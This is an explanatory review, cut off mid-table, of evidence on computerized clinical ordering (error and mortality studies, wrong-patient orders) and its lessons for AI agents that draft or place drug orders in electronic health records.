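# What two decades of computerized clinical ordering show about AI agents that write orders

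## How a clinical order is written, checked and carried out

A clinical order is an entry in a patient's record with an instruction to give a drug, run a test or perform a procedure. For most of the twentieth century, doctors wrote orders by hand, and a nurse or clerk copied them for the pharmacy. Prescribers now enter them in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds a patient's record and sends orders to pharmacies, laboratories and wards. The part of the EHR used for ordering is called computerized physician order entry (CPOE). CPOE was still rare when *Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) with Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSSs)* (Kaushal and Bates, 2001) reviewed the early evidence. The review cites a survey of 668 hospitals in which 15% had at least partly installed it.

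Researchers have since spent two decades studying the errors that computerized ordering prevented and the new ones it caused. Their work matters again because language models have begun to write orders. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools, some of which can change a record. It may prepare a draft order, which takes effect only when a person approves it, or release a direct order, which no person has approved individually. Both require write access, which is permission to create or change entries in the record rather than only read them.

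Evidence on the agents themselves is limited. The short review *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) found mostly technical validation studies, proofs of concept and conceptual frameworks, with little prospective evaluation in routine care. Anyone deciding today whether to give an agent write access therefore has to rely on evidence from people ordering by computer, and ask at each step whether an agent would fail in the same way.

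### One drug order, start to finish

Suppose a 74-year-old man is in hospital with pneumonia and spends nearly all day in bed. Lying still raises his risk of a blood clot, so his resident decides to give him 40 mg of enoxaparin, a drug that slows clotting, by injection under the skin once a day.

The resident opens the EHR and selects the man from a list or by searching. Almost every later step depends on this choice. Kaushal and Bates warned in 2001 that a physician could open the wrong record from a rounding list, much as one could pick up the wrong paper chart. The resident can catch the mistake by checking the name, date of birth and, if there is one, the photograph at the top of the screen.

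Next come the drug, dose, unit, route and frequency. Each is a separate field and can be wrong on its own. Enoxaparin shows why the unit needs its own field. A 40 mg dose equals 4,000 international units, so "40 units" would be a hundredth of the intended dose. Even the most basic order entry systems accept only complete orders in a standard format, so they catch an order with no route, but the most basic ones don't check whether a complete order is correct.

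The resident may not type much of this. A default is a value the software fills in unless the prescriber changes it. An order set is a prepared group of orders for a common situation, such as admission with pneumonia, and it may include enoxaparin with the box already ticked. Both save time and steer people towards usual practice. But a default influences people just as strongly when it is wrong, and Kaushal and Bates listed incorrect dosing suggestions among the ways these systems could do harm.

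While the resident fills in the form, clinical decision support (CDS) software checks the order or suggests others, usually by fixed rules. It can compare the drug with the patient's allergies, laboratory results and other drugs. It can also suggest what Kaushal and Bates call corollary orders, which detect or reduce the side effects of the first order. Their example is a prompt to order glucose checks after insulin. A sensible rule for enoxaparin checks the man's kidney function, because the kidneys clear the drug, and whether he already takes another anticoagulant. If a rule fires, the resident sees an alert, a warning that the order may be unsafe. Placing the order anyway is called an override. A few alerts are hard stops, which block the order and which the prescriber cannot dismiss alone. These checks depend on what is in the record, so if another clinic prescribed a second anticoagulant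 and nobody entered it, the rule cannot detect it.

The resident then signs the order, which makes it active and records who is responsible for it. This is the last point at which the person who formed the plan can check the order against it.

A pharmacist then verifies the order against the patient's record, usually without seeing the patient. The pharmacist can catch a dose too large for failing kidneys, a duplicate order, or a drug that doesn't fit the diagnosis, and can call the resident with questions. After verification, the pharmacy or a locked cabinet on the ward dispenses a syringe. A check at this stage can catch the wrong product or strength.

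At the bedside, the nurse scans the barcodes on the man's wristband and the syringe. The software compares both with his active orders and displays a warning if the patient, drug or time doesn't match. Nurses sometimes use workarounds, which are ways of getting the work done that bypass a step the system was designed to enforce. For instance, they may scan a spare copy of the wristband kept away from the bed. The next step is administration, the injection itself. At this point the nurse may notice uncharted bleeding, or the man may say that he already takes a blood thinner at home.

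In the last stage, monitoring, staff watch for bleeding and check blood counts, because enoxaparin can occasionally cause a dangerous fall in platelets. Monitoring can limit an injury, but by then the patient has already received the drug.

The checks in this chain compare different things. A barcode scan compares the syringe and the wristband with the order, so if the resident wrote the order in the wrong man's record, the scan will show a match for the wrong man. The pharmacist compares the order with the record, and a plausible order in the wrong record may look fine. Adding more checks late in the chain therefore does less than one might expect to catch an order that was wrong from the beginning, whether a resident or an agent wrote it.

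### Errors and injuries

The research counts medication errors and adverse drug events separately. A medication error is a failure in ordering, transcribing, dispensing, giving or monitoring a drug, whether or not it harms anyone. An adverse drug event is an injury caused by the use of a drug. An amoxicillin order that omits the route is a medication error, but probably a harmless one. Ordering amoxicillin for a patient who once had a severe allergic reaction to penicillin is an error that could cause injury. Researchers call this a potential adverse drug event, and a nurse or pharmacist may still intercept the order. If a patient with a known penicillin allergy receives ampicillin and develops a rash, the event was preventable. No ordering system could have prevented the same rash in a patient with no known allergy, so that event counts as nonpreventable.

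Errors are common, but injuries are much rarer. The few hospitals that had measured adverse drug events by 2001 found 2 to 7 per 100 admissions. A study can therefore easily show fewer errors but record too few injuries to tell whether patients were better off.

In a study of adult inpatients published by Bates and colleagues in 1995 and cited by Kaushal and Bates, 56% of preventable injuries arose at ordering, 34% at administration, 6% at transcribing and 4% at dispensing. The exact split should not carry much weight today, because the data date from when orders were written on paper and observational studies of nurses also found many errors at administration. The ranking is still informative. An agent that writes orders works at the stage that produced the most preventable harm, which is a reason both to want help there and to be careful about who provides it. About a third of the harm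 arose at the bedside, where a better-written order helps only a little.

### Why an order differs from a note

Language models were drafting clinical notes before they drafted orders, but the two carry different risks. An error in a note does harm only when somebody reads it and acts on it, as can happen when a wrong drug list leads to a wrong prescription.

An active order triggers other steps without anyone making a new decision. It puts a task on the nurse's list, prints a label in the pharmacy and allows the medication cabinet drawer to open. It may also trigger further orders, such as blood tests. Everyone who receives the order has reason to assume that a competent person intended it. Cancelling it an hour later removes it from the list but does not undo a dose already given. Kaushal and Bates pointed out early on that order entry therefore needs to be much more reliable than a system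 that only reports laboratory results.

Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), writing in *Agentic AI in Healthcare* for the trade association of EHR vendors and a committee of physicians, make a related point about agents, using a colonoscopy referral as an example. A generative assistant might draft a scheduling message, whereas an agent could find the eligible patient, check the information, make contact, book a slot and trigger the preparation instructions, with no person involved unless it flags a problem. They conclude that hospitals must govern the steps an agent takes as well as its answer, and note that these steps happen faster than anyone can watch, so supervision has to rely largely on the log. That may be good enough for a scheduling error, but a log reviewed the next morning may reveal a wrong drug order only after the patient has received the drug.

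### How an agent reads and writes

An agent can reach the record in two ways. One is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the common standard through which outside software reads from and writes to health records. The agent sends a request over the network, and the record system returns structured data: the patient's allergies, say, or the latest creatinine, a blood test of kidney function. To write, it sends a block of data of its own and asks the system to create an entry. The standard's name for a drug order is MedicationRequest. Simplified, the enoxaparin order looks like this:

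| Field | Value | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| status | draft | whether anyone may act on it yet |
| intent | order | a suggestion, a plan or an instruction |
| subject | Patient/48213 | whose record it goes into |
| medication | enoxaparin | the drug |
| dose quantity | 40 | the amount |
| dose unit | mg | what the amount counts |
| route | subcutaneous | how it enters the body |
| timing | once every 24 hours | the frequency |
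| requester | Practitioner/771 | who answers for it |

This order identifies the patient by a string of digits. A person who picks the wrong patient from a list might notice an unfamiliar face or age, but an agent that carries over the wrong identifier gets no such cue unless its designers make it fetch and check the patient's name. In the first row, the standard uses "draft" for a request that is not yet ready to act on and "active" for one that is. That word, and who has permission to change it, can be the only difference between a draft order and a direct order. A hospital can enforce the difference by having the record system refuse active orders from the agent's account, which is much firmer than instructing the agent to write only drafts.

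The other way is to operate the screens as a person does. OpenAI's *computer using agent*, an explainer of the company's early model of this kind, describes how the model takes in current and past screenshots, reasons about the next step, then clicks, scrolls or types. It repeats this cycle until it judges the task complete or needs the user's input. That version prompted the user for confirmation before sensitive actions such as entering login details. This approach is useful because it works with software that has no suitable connection for outside programs.

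The two routes probably fail in different ways, though this is inferred from how they work, not measured. A FHIR request has labelled fields that the receiving system can validate and restrict individually, but alerts built into the order-entry screen may not run on it unless somebody has set up the same checks for that route. An agent working through the screens gets every alert a doctor would, but it can also click "override". If it uses a doctor's login, the EHR may be unable to distinguish its actions from the doctor's.

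### Five levels of autonomy

"AI that writes orders" covers arrangements with very different risks. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, treats drafting an order set for a clinician's approval and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026) turns that distinction into a five-level scale. The right-hand column below applies each level to the enoxaparin order.

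| Level | Name | What the software would do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows kidney function and current drugs |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends enoxaparin; the resident writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the full order, which waits for the resident's signature |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Releases the order for patients who fit set limits |
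| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Starts, adjusts and stops the drug over the stay as results come in |

The level depends on whether the software has authority to execute and whether a person authorizes the particular case. Other features, such as how far ahead the software acts and whether it can change its own scope, describe the arrangement further. At A2 the software begins to prepare something executable, and at A3 it begins to execute without anyone approving the case at the time. Draft orders are therefore A2, and direct orders are A3 or A4. Utah has already tested the upper part of the scale by letting an AI system renew prescriptions. Liu and Liu say that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate, and they do not argue that everyone should move to higher levels.

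A2 requires authorization that is explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who signs twenty drafts in a minute has explicitly approved each one, but it is hard to call those approvals informed. People tend to accept a computer's output, or the absence of a warning, without enough checking, which is known as automation bias. Where this bias is strong, an arrangement that is formally A2 may work much like A3.

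The scale classifies a task and an action within a particular workflow, so a whole product has no level. The products of 2026 support this choice.

The clearest case is Oracle's Clinical AI Agent, which already wrote notes from recorded visits in the United States. Oracle (2026) announced in a press release on 2 February that the agent would also draft orders for laboratory tests, imaging, new and refilled prescriptions, and follow-up appointments. The software picks up the orders a clinician speaks during the visit and fills in the details from the patient's order history, the physician's favorite orders and the organization's preferences. The physician then reviews and approves the orders, which makes this an example of A2. In late November 2026 Oracle's product page still used the words "drafting notes and orders", while it listed other functions, such as tracking whether a patient is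 ready for discharge, as planned.

Two features of this design matter for safety. Turning speech into an order is a form of transcription, the step that computerized entry was supposed to remove. When a doctor names a drug but no dose, a dose taken from past orders acts as a default, but the software may choose a different one for each patient, and nobody can inspect it in advance. The press release calls the drafts "highly accurate" but gives no error rate.

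Epic, another large EHR vendor, is harder to classify. Its tool for outpatient visits went live first at Ochsner Health in Louisiana, according to *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026). The tool draws insights from patient records, and that function alone is A0 or A1. An order the software suggests is A1 if the clinician still has to write it and A2 if it comes ready to sign. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reported in October that Epic's agents could now read from outside applications and perform tasks in them. The same month, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) described another project, which was still exploratory. Epic plans both incoming and outgoing connections for 2027, according to *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026). Which tasks outside software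 may perform, and who controls its access, were still under discussion in November. Incoming connections raise the write-access question directly for hospitals, since the connecting agent may come from another company.

Computer-use agents, which operate software through its screens, became commercially available for health records on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) lists the areas of work with its partners as authorization requests to insurers, referrals, discharge planning and outreach between visits, but not drug orders. In the company's tests, the agents worked through simulated EHR inboxes, and physician reviewers rated 99% of their actions safe. *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026) describes one such task, in which the agent read a child's fracture notes and weight log, then drafted ibuprofen dosing instructions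 for the caregiver and a chart note. It left the message unsent and the note unsigned for a clinician to approve, which is A2.

But an agent that can type a message and leave it unsent also has access to the send button. OpenAI says organizations can configure approvals and agent access and keep audit logs, so the agent's level depends partly on the customer's settings. If a hospital gives such an agent access to order entry and removes the approval step, the agent moves from A2 to A3 without any change to the model.

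## What computerized ordering did to errors and deaths

Computerized ordering usually reduced medication errors, but the evidence that it reduced injuries is weaker. At one children's hospital, the death rate among transferred patients more than doubled in the months after the switch to computerized ordering.

### Errors fell more than injuries

The best-known early success came from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Bates, Leape and colleagues, in *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (1998), counted serious medication errors on six medical and surgical units, for six months before the hospital introduced computerized ordering and nine months afterwards. An error was serious if it injured a patient or could have done so, and they left out any error that somebody caught before it reached the patient. The rate fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000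 patient-days. (A ward with 20 patients accumulates 20 patient-days every day.)

Besides replacing handwritten orders, the software checked doses against normal ranges, showed relevant laboratory results during ordering, prompted for follow-on orders and looked for conflicts with allergies and other drugs, according to a 2011 summary on PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The 55% is therefore the combined effect of order entry and fairly rich decision support. It also comes from a before-and-after comparison. The researchers did randomize which units also got a team intervention that changed the pharmacists' role, but that intervention made no further difference.

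The 55% reduction combines two results. Preventable injuries fell 17%, from 4.69 to 3.88 per 1,000 patient-days, a drop that could easily be chance (P = .37). Potentially harmful errors that injured nobody fell 84%, from 5.99 to 0.98, which accounted for about six-sevenths of the total reduction.

One reason for the gap is that injuries are rare. On a rough calculation that treats injuries as independent events, a study would need around 100,000 patient-days before the change and another 100,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 17%, the fall observed in preventable injuries. Detecting the much larger fall in near misses would take only about 2,200 in each period. Studies that count all adverse drug events would also show a smaller percentage fall, because most of these injuries are not preventable. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication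 Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review, puts the preventable share in hospitals at about 27%, so halving the preventable injuries would lower the total by only about 14%.

Rarity is probably only part of the explanation. The errors that software removes most reliably, such as a missing route or an unreadable dose, are ones a pharmacist would often have questioned anyway.

Later studies in other hospitals found smaller gains than Boston's. AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of computer order entry on prevention of serious medication errors* (2011) summarizes Walsh and colleagues' 2008 study of a commercial system for hospitalized children over 16 months. Serious errors that reached patients fell modestly, and injuries did not fall overall. Dosing errors, the most common kind in children, were as frequent as before, even though the system had features meant to prevent them.

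### The pooled evidence

AHRQ drew on 27 systematic reviews and found moderate-strength evidence that computerized ordering reduces medication errors and low-strength evidence that it reduces adverse drug events. These grades apply to the direction of the effect, whose measured size depends heavily on how researchers studied it.

An overview of earlier reviews reported pooled reductions of 54% to 92% in errors and 35% to 53% in adverse drug events, but most of the studies in those reviews had no control group. A 2021 review accepted only randomized trials and interrupted time series, which take repeated measurements to separate a sudden change from an existing trend. Two studies of errors gave an odds ratio of 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.79, so the data fit anything from a fall of about two-thirds in the odds of an error to a rise of nearly 80%. For adverse drug events,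 the odds ratio was 0.24, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.50. Both trials behind that figure had found a significant reduction, but their results differed so much that the pooled result was not significant. The review still rated the certainty of the finding on errors as "moderate", which seems generous for an interval that wide.

The evidence is firmer for improving a system that a hospital already has. Additions such as barcoding, patient verification and closer surveillance by pharmacists lowered the odds of an error by about 15% and of an adverse drug event by about 18%, and neither interval included zero effect. This comparison is also more useful for anyone considering an agent, because an agent introduced today mostly replaces or assists a person who already orders by computer. By 2014, 97% of US acute care hospitals outside the federal system had a certified EHR. An agent can't repeat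 the gains from legible, complete orders, so its developers would have to show an improvement over current practice. The improvements measured from that starting point are much smaller than 55%.

The same review also covered harms. In one meta-analysis, prescribing errors fell by 71% after hospitals adopted computerized ordering, while other errors, such as duplicate orders, became 85% more frequent. Another pooled five studies of patient harm and found no significant effect, but the interval was too wide (a relative risk between 0.18 and 8.38) to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. A third found that errors caused by the ordering system itself affected between 0.3% and 6.3% of prescriptions and made up between 6% and 78% of all prescribing errors. A high share can accompany a fall in total errors, because a system that removes most of the old errors leaves its own as a large part of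 what remains. Nearly all of this work measured benefits in one set of hospitals and harms in another, and AHRQ concluded that the net benefit was difficult to estimate.

Researchers have tested decision support far more rigorously than order entry itself. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials, most of them randomized, with 1.2 million patients. On average, the software raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, which would take the typical control group from 39% to about 45%. The gain for prescribing alone was 4.4 points. Thirty trials also reported clinical endpoints, including blood pressure targets, bleeding and death, and the median gain in these was 0.3 points, so, as in Boston, patient outcomes improved less than clinicians' practice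 did.

### New errors from the same software

Koppel, Metlay and colleagues documented errors that a computerized ordering system caused in *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005), while most early studies had counted the errors that computers prevented. They worked from 2002 to 2004 at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, a large teaching hospital that had used a widely sold ordering system since 1997. They held 32 long interviews and five focus groups, followed doctors and nurses at work, watched pharmacists review orders, and surveyed 261 interns and residents. They had not expected their central finding and doubted they would have found it without open-ended interviews.

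"Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors" identified 22 ways in which one hospital's ordering system made medication errors more likely. Ten arose because information was missing, late or scattered over several computer systems, and the other twelve because the software's rules did not match how the hospital's staff worked.

The list of doses on the ordering screen is a good example of the information problem. It showed the sizes the pharmacy kept in stock. If the usual dose of a drug was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy bought 10 mg tablets, the screen showed 10 mg, and some doctors took that for the lowest effective dose. In the survey, 73% had used the display in the previous three months to work out a low dose of a drug they rarely prescribed. Doctors also had to order a new dose and cancel the old one separately, so a doctor who meant to change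 a dose could leave the patient on both. About half of those surveyed had been at least several hours late in cancelling a drug because they could not see the patient's full drug list, which could take up to 20 screens to view.

One mismatch with working habits involved the word "tomorrow". A surgeon finishing late might ask for a drug or blood test at 7 a.m. tomorrow. If the intern entered the order for "tomorrow" after midnight, the date had already changed, and the patient waited an extra 24 hours.

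An agent would probably do better on some of these errors and no better on others, though this is an inference from how they arose. It can request every active drug at once, so the 20 screens matter less. But it could draw the same wrong conclusion from a list of stocked strengths, especially if the data doesn't label them as stock. An agent that creates new orders through FHIR would also leave the old one running unless its designers make cancellation part of the same task. Agents now turn spoken instructions into orders, so the error with "tomorrow" could recur too.

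Koppel and colleagues acknowledged that they recorded risks reported by doctors, not injuries, and had no comparison with paper. Pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%, so many of the errors would have been stopped at that stage. The abstract slightly overstates the survey results. According to the abstract, three-quarters of the doctors had observed each risk, but the published figures range from 51% to 92%, and the survey covered fewer than half of the 22 types of risk.

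Critics quickly objected that the study covered one hospital and a system first developed in the late 1960s, which the vendor had stopped selling (Chin, 2005, *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds*). David Bates, who had led the Boston study, added that nobody had measured whether error rates went up or down. Carolyn Clancy, director of AHRQ, which had funded Koppel's study, described such problems as typical of products early in their implementation, although the hospital had been using this one for five years when the study began. Koppel granted that newer systems had fixed many of the old faults but said they had introduced new ones.

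A study of a different system gives his answer some support. Shulman, Singer and colleagues (2005), in *Medication errors*, compared handwritten with computerized orders in a London intensive care unit, where the new software had no decision support. The share of prescriptions with an error fell from 6.7% to 4.8%. But all three errors that could have killed or permanently harmed a patient occurred on the computer, though staff caught each one in time. In one, a prescriber using drop-down menus ordered 7 mg of diamorphine per kilogram of body weight instead of 7 mg in total, a potential seventyfold overdose. Three cases are too few to show that the computer made grave errors more common. The computer period included 70% of the prescriptions, so all three would fall there by chance about a third of the time even if the computer made such errors no more likely. The diamorphine order does show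 that a small slip in a menu can produce a complete, legible order for an enormous dose.

### Three children's hospitals, one vendor

The most alarming result came from Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) tested whether computerized ordering had reduced deaths among children transferred there from other hospitals for specialized care. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 such children died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%), compared with about 15 expected at the earlier rate. After adjustment for other factors that predict death, the odds of dying were still 3.28 times as high as before the change (confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

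Two other children's hospitals later installed ordering systems from the same vendor, Cerner, with different results. Del Beccaro and colleagues reported in 2006 that intensive care deaths at Seattle Children's Hospital had not changed, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (2011). A study led by Christopher Longhurst found that deaths fell 20% across Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford. The hospital announced the finding in *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010).

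| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched on | October 2002 | 2003 | November 2007 |
| Patients studied | Children transferred from other hospitals | Children in intensive care | Inpatients across the hospital |
| Follow-up | 5 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| Death rate | Rose from 2.80% to 6.57% | No change found | Fell by 20% |
| Order sets | None that worked well | Standardized sets | Paper sets already in use |
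| Urgent drugs | Only through the new system | A separate route for emergencies | Reached patients 20% sooner after ordering |

Delay is the most plausible explanation for the Pittsburgh result. Before the change, doctors could write orders while a child was still on the way. Afterwards they had to wait until the child had arrived and staff had registered the admission. The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006) reports that doctors entered orders slowly without working order sets, and that a nurse then had to activate the orders and the pharmacy had to process them before the nurse could get the drug. In *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006), Joseph Carcillo, one of the paper's main authors, estimated that an order for a child entering intensive care could take 10 to 20 clicks. While a pharmacist worked on one order, the doctor could not enter more. Nurses had previously prepared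 urgent drugs straight from a cabinet near the bed, but after the change they needed an order in the computer first.

The Hospitalist also notes that an earlier study at the same hospital found significantly fewer adverse drug events after the same system was introduced. Both findings can be true, because a correct drug given twenty minutes late may not count as a medication error or a drug injury, yet for a child in shock the delay may do more harm than most wrong doses. A hospital that tracked only medication errors could have concluded that the project was going well.

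Before Seattle's launch, its leaders and Pittsburgh's identified what had gone wrong and agreed on remedies: standardized order sets and other ways to speed up entry, a way to get drugs outside the system in an emergency, and an emphasis on doctors and nurses talking face to face. According to AHRQ PSNet, the Seattle researchers considered these lessons essential to their result.

Faster care may explain Stanford's fall in deaths, just as slower care may explain Pittsburgh's rise. Longhurst told Healthcare Innovation, in *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), that the hospital saw no statistically significant change in harm from drugs, which was already low, but that it completed urgent orders for drugs, scans and laboratory tests faster. He also thought that doctors might be making better decisions because they could read nurses' notes away from the bedside. The study did not test either hypothesis.

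### What a before-and-after comparison cannot show

All three studies compared a hospital with its own past, so their results include the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. In *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) listed several changes in Pittsburgh besides the software itself: the ban on orders before arrival, a move from a satellite pharmacy to a central one, greater distance between nurses and doctors during ordering, and new staff roles. Most of those changes don't require computerized ordering. Season was another possible explanation, because the launch was in October and follow-up ran through the winter. Han and colleagues compared matching five-month periods and still found more deaths, which makes season an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out the other changes.

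Just as the pharmacy may explain the deaths in Pittsburgh, other changes may explain the drop in deaths at Stanford. Around the time the ordering system launched, Stanford also introduced rapid response teams for deteriorating patients, adjusted intensive care staffing and started a residency for new nurses. The researchers compared deaths with the number expected from 42 similar hospitals, which helps to account for trends shared by children's hospitals but cannot separate the software's effect from that of Stanford's other projects. The estimate was also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 0.8% to 40%, and Longhurst called the finding a correlation.

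The speed of the launch doesn't, on its own, explain well why Pittsburgh's results differed from Stanford's. Pittsburgh switched the whole hospital over in six days, and *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?*, a 2007 commentary, criticized both that pace and the three-month gap between training and launch. But Stanford also had a "big-bang" launch, according to *Finally some good news about CPOE* in Today's Hospitalist. Unlike Pittsburgh, Stanford had five years of other hospitals' experience to draw on, a heavily customized system, and order sets that its doctors already knew on paper.

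The three death rates also measure different things. Children being transferred between hospitals are a small group who need drugs quickly, and a hospital-wide average might not show it if delays killed some of them. The Seattle and Stanford results therefore do not refute Pittsburgh's, but they do show that buying this vendor's system did not inevitably lead to harm.

### Carrying a result to another hospital

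Longhurst concluded from his own study, and from a simulation test in which the best-performing hospitals used different vendors, that "it's not the software, it's how you implement it." That slightly overstates the case, because the clicks and the locked orders in Pittsburgh were properties of the software as installed there. But he was right that the choice of vendor predicted little. The effect depended on the software together with the order sets, staffing, pharmacy and emergency habits around it, which differ between hospitals.

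The trials that Kwan and colleagues pooled support a general claim better than three hospitals can, because their results varied far more than chance would explain. A quarter of the trials reported gains above 10 percentage points, and one reported a gain of 62 points. Gains were larger in children's care and where few patients were already receiving the recommended care, but accounting for both factors left the variation essentially unchanged. After more than 100 trials, Kwan and colleagues still described achieving a worthwhile improvement as "largely a case of trial and error".

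There is no comparable body of trials for agents, so we can only infer whether the same holds for them. Some of an agent's performance should carry over between hospitals. A model that reliably turns "enoxaparin forty milligrams once a day" into the right fields in one hospital will probably do so in the next. But whether the order suits the patient depends on how complete the record is, which checks run on the agent's route into the EHR, and what the reviewing doctor has time to notice. Oracle's agent fills in missing details from each organization's preferences, and OpenAI lets customers configure approvals and access. Two hospitals with the same product can therefore have agents that behave differently, perhaps more so than two copies of an older ordering system with fixed screens. Results may also stop applying at a single site, since a vendor can replace the underlying model without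 any visible change on the ward.

An AI agent could reduce the problem Pittsburgh had or recreate it in a new form. It can fill in an order without 10 to 20 clicks, and it could draft a set of orders while the ambulance is still on the road. But if the only doctor who can sign them is holding a child's airway open, even correct drafts will be no faster than the old screens. Seattle's separate emergency route seems worth keeping whether people or agents write the orders.

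Direct orders would remove that wait, and one result from the trials suggests they would have more effect than advice does. Decision support that could also carry out the recommended action achieved gains 4.4 percentage points larger than decision support that could not. This is only a hint, because the comparison was between different trials and the feature dropped out of the final statistical model. Kwan and colleagues also expected the modest effect of alerting clinicians to limit the benefit of even excellent AI. An agent with authority to act avoids that limit, but it also removes whatever protection patients got from clinicians ignoring bad advice. In the studies AHRQ reviewed, the share of alerts that were clinically relevant ranged from 8% to 83%.

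Stanford's preparation is the most useful precedent for a hospital that has to decide without local evidence. Because of the Pittsburgh paper, Stanford's leaders put deaths on a dashboard of 32 indicators for the hospital's board, which also showed the time from an urgent order to its result. Both measures would matter just as much for an AI agent, because counting wrong orders would miss correct orders that came too late.

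## Choosing the right patient

An order can have the right drug, dose, and timing but be entered in the wrong patient's record, where later checks may not catch the error.

Interviews with clinicians soon after they ordered for the wrong patient suggest that most of these errors follow an interruption. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that interruptions accounted for 80.6% of them, and clicks on an adjacent row of the patient list for only 10.6%. Early studies, which relied on surveys and focus groups, had attributed the errors to those adjacent-row clicks. An interruption can lead to an error when a nurse asks about a second patient while the doctor has the first one's record open, and the doctor orders what the nurse wanted without switching records. One physician quoted in a Swiss survey,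 *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, had clicked on a patient's name and carried on, and only later realized that the previous patient's record was still open.

Similarities between patients raise the risk of wrong-patient orders. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023), a review of 15 American studies, lists similar surnames, similar ages and nearby beds among the risk factors. Newborn twins have all three. In six newborn intensive care units, *Risk of wrong patient orders among multiple vs singleton births* found 66.0 suspected wrong-patient orders per 100,000 for twins and other multiples, compared with 41.7 for single babies. Hospitals typically gave newborns temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson". When one unit switched to names based on the mother's, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson", the odds of a near miss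 fell by 36%, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a summary of work by the patient-safety researcher Jason Adelman and colleagues.

### Counting the orders that prescribers take back

Hospitals used to rely on staff to report wrong-patient orders, and the reports suggested about nine a year in an average hospital. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched the order records instead. Their retract-and-reorder measure flags an order if the clinician who placed it cancels it within 10 minutes and then places it for a different patient within the next 10. For example, if a resident orders enoxaparin for one man at 10:02, cancels it at 10:05 and orders it for another man at 10:06, the measure flags the first order because the resident probably meant it for the second man.

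The researchers checked the flags by telephoning the clinicians soon afterwards and asking what had happened. Of 223 flagged events, 170 were wrong-patient orders (76.2%, confidence interval 70.6% to 81.9%). Many of the false alarms came from specialist rounds, such as those for intravenous nutrition, where clinicians cancelled orders quickly for other reasons.

Of the orders the measure flagged, 76% were for the wrong patient. It is unknown what share of all wrong-patient orders the measure detects, and telephoning clinicians can't establish this, because they can't describe errors they never noticed.

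Using this measure, Adelman and colleagues estimated that clinicians in four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University calculates that this was 58 per 100,000 orders, that one provider in six made the error, and that one inpatient in 37 had an order meant for somebody else. The later studies that Garrod and colleagues reviewed generally found rates of 32 to 61 per 100,000 orders, but 142 to 202 in emergency departments.

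### Prompts, photographs and open records

Automatic counting produced enough events to test remedies in randomized trials. In the second part of the 2013 study, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 providers to three groups and compared 901,776 ordering sessions. When providers in the first group opened the order screen, they saw the patient's name, sex and age and clicked once to confirm. The second group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before reaching the screen. The third group did neither. Relative to the third group, the click lowered the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (confidence interval 2% to 28%), and the typing lowered them by 40% (29% to 50%).

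Typing probably works better because the clinician has to think about whom the order is for. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that an emergency department that introduced the same function recorded 35% fewer near misses over eight weeks. Some clinicians there said they had begun to notice a wrong selection before the prompt appeared.

Typing the patient's identifiers took clinicians 6.6 seconds per session in Adelman's trial. A later trial found about 90 flagged sessions per 100,000. At that rate, typing the identifiers in 100,000 sessions would take about 183 hours and prevent about 36 flagged events, or one for every five hours of work.

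Patient photographs take almost no time to use once they are in the record. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of a flagged event in a children's hospital system when the record had a photo. The study was observational, so children with photos may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

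Checking a drug against the patient's known conditions has a weaker record of preventing wrong-patient orders. When alerts appeared for drugs that matched nothing on the patient's problem list, clinicians added more than three times as many problems to the lists, but wrong-patient events did not change significantly (AHRQ, 2022).

Federal guidance in 2016 also recommended, based on expert opinion, that an EHR show only one patient's record at a time. In *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019), Adelman's group randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians in New York to work with either one record open or up to four, and followed 12.1 million orders. The table gives flagged sessions per 100,000.

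| Setting | Limited to one record | Up to four allowed | Sessions in the four-record group with only one open |
|---|---|---|---|
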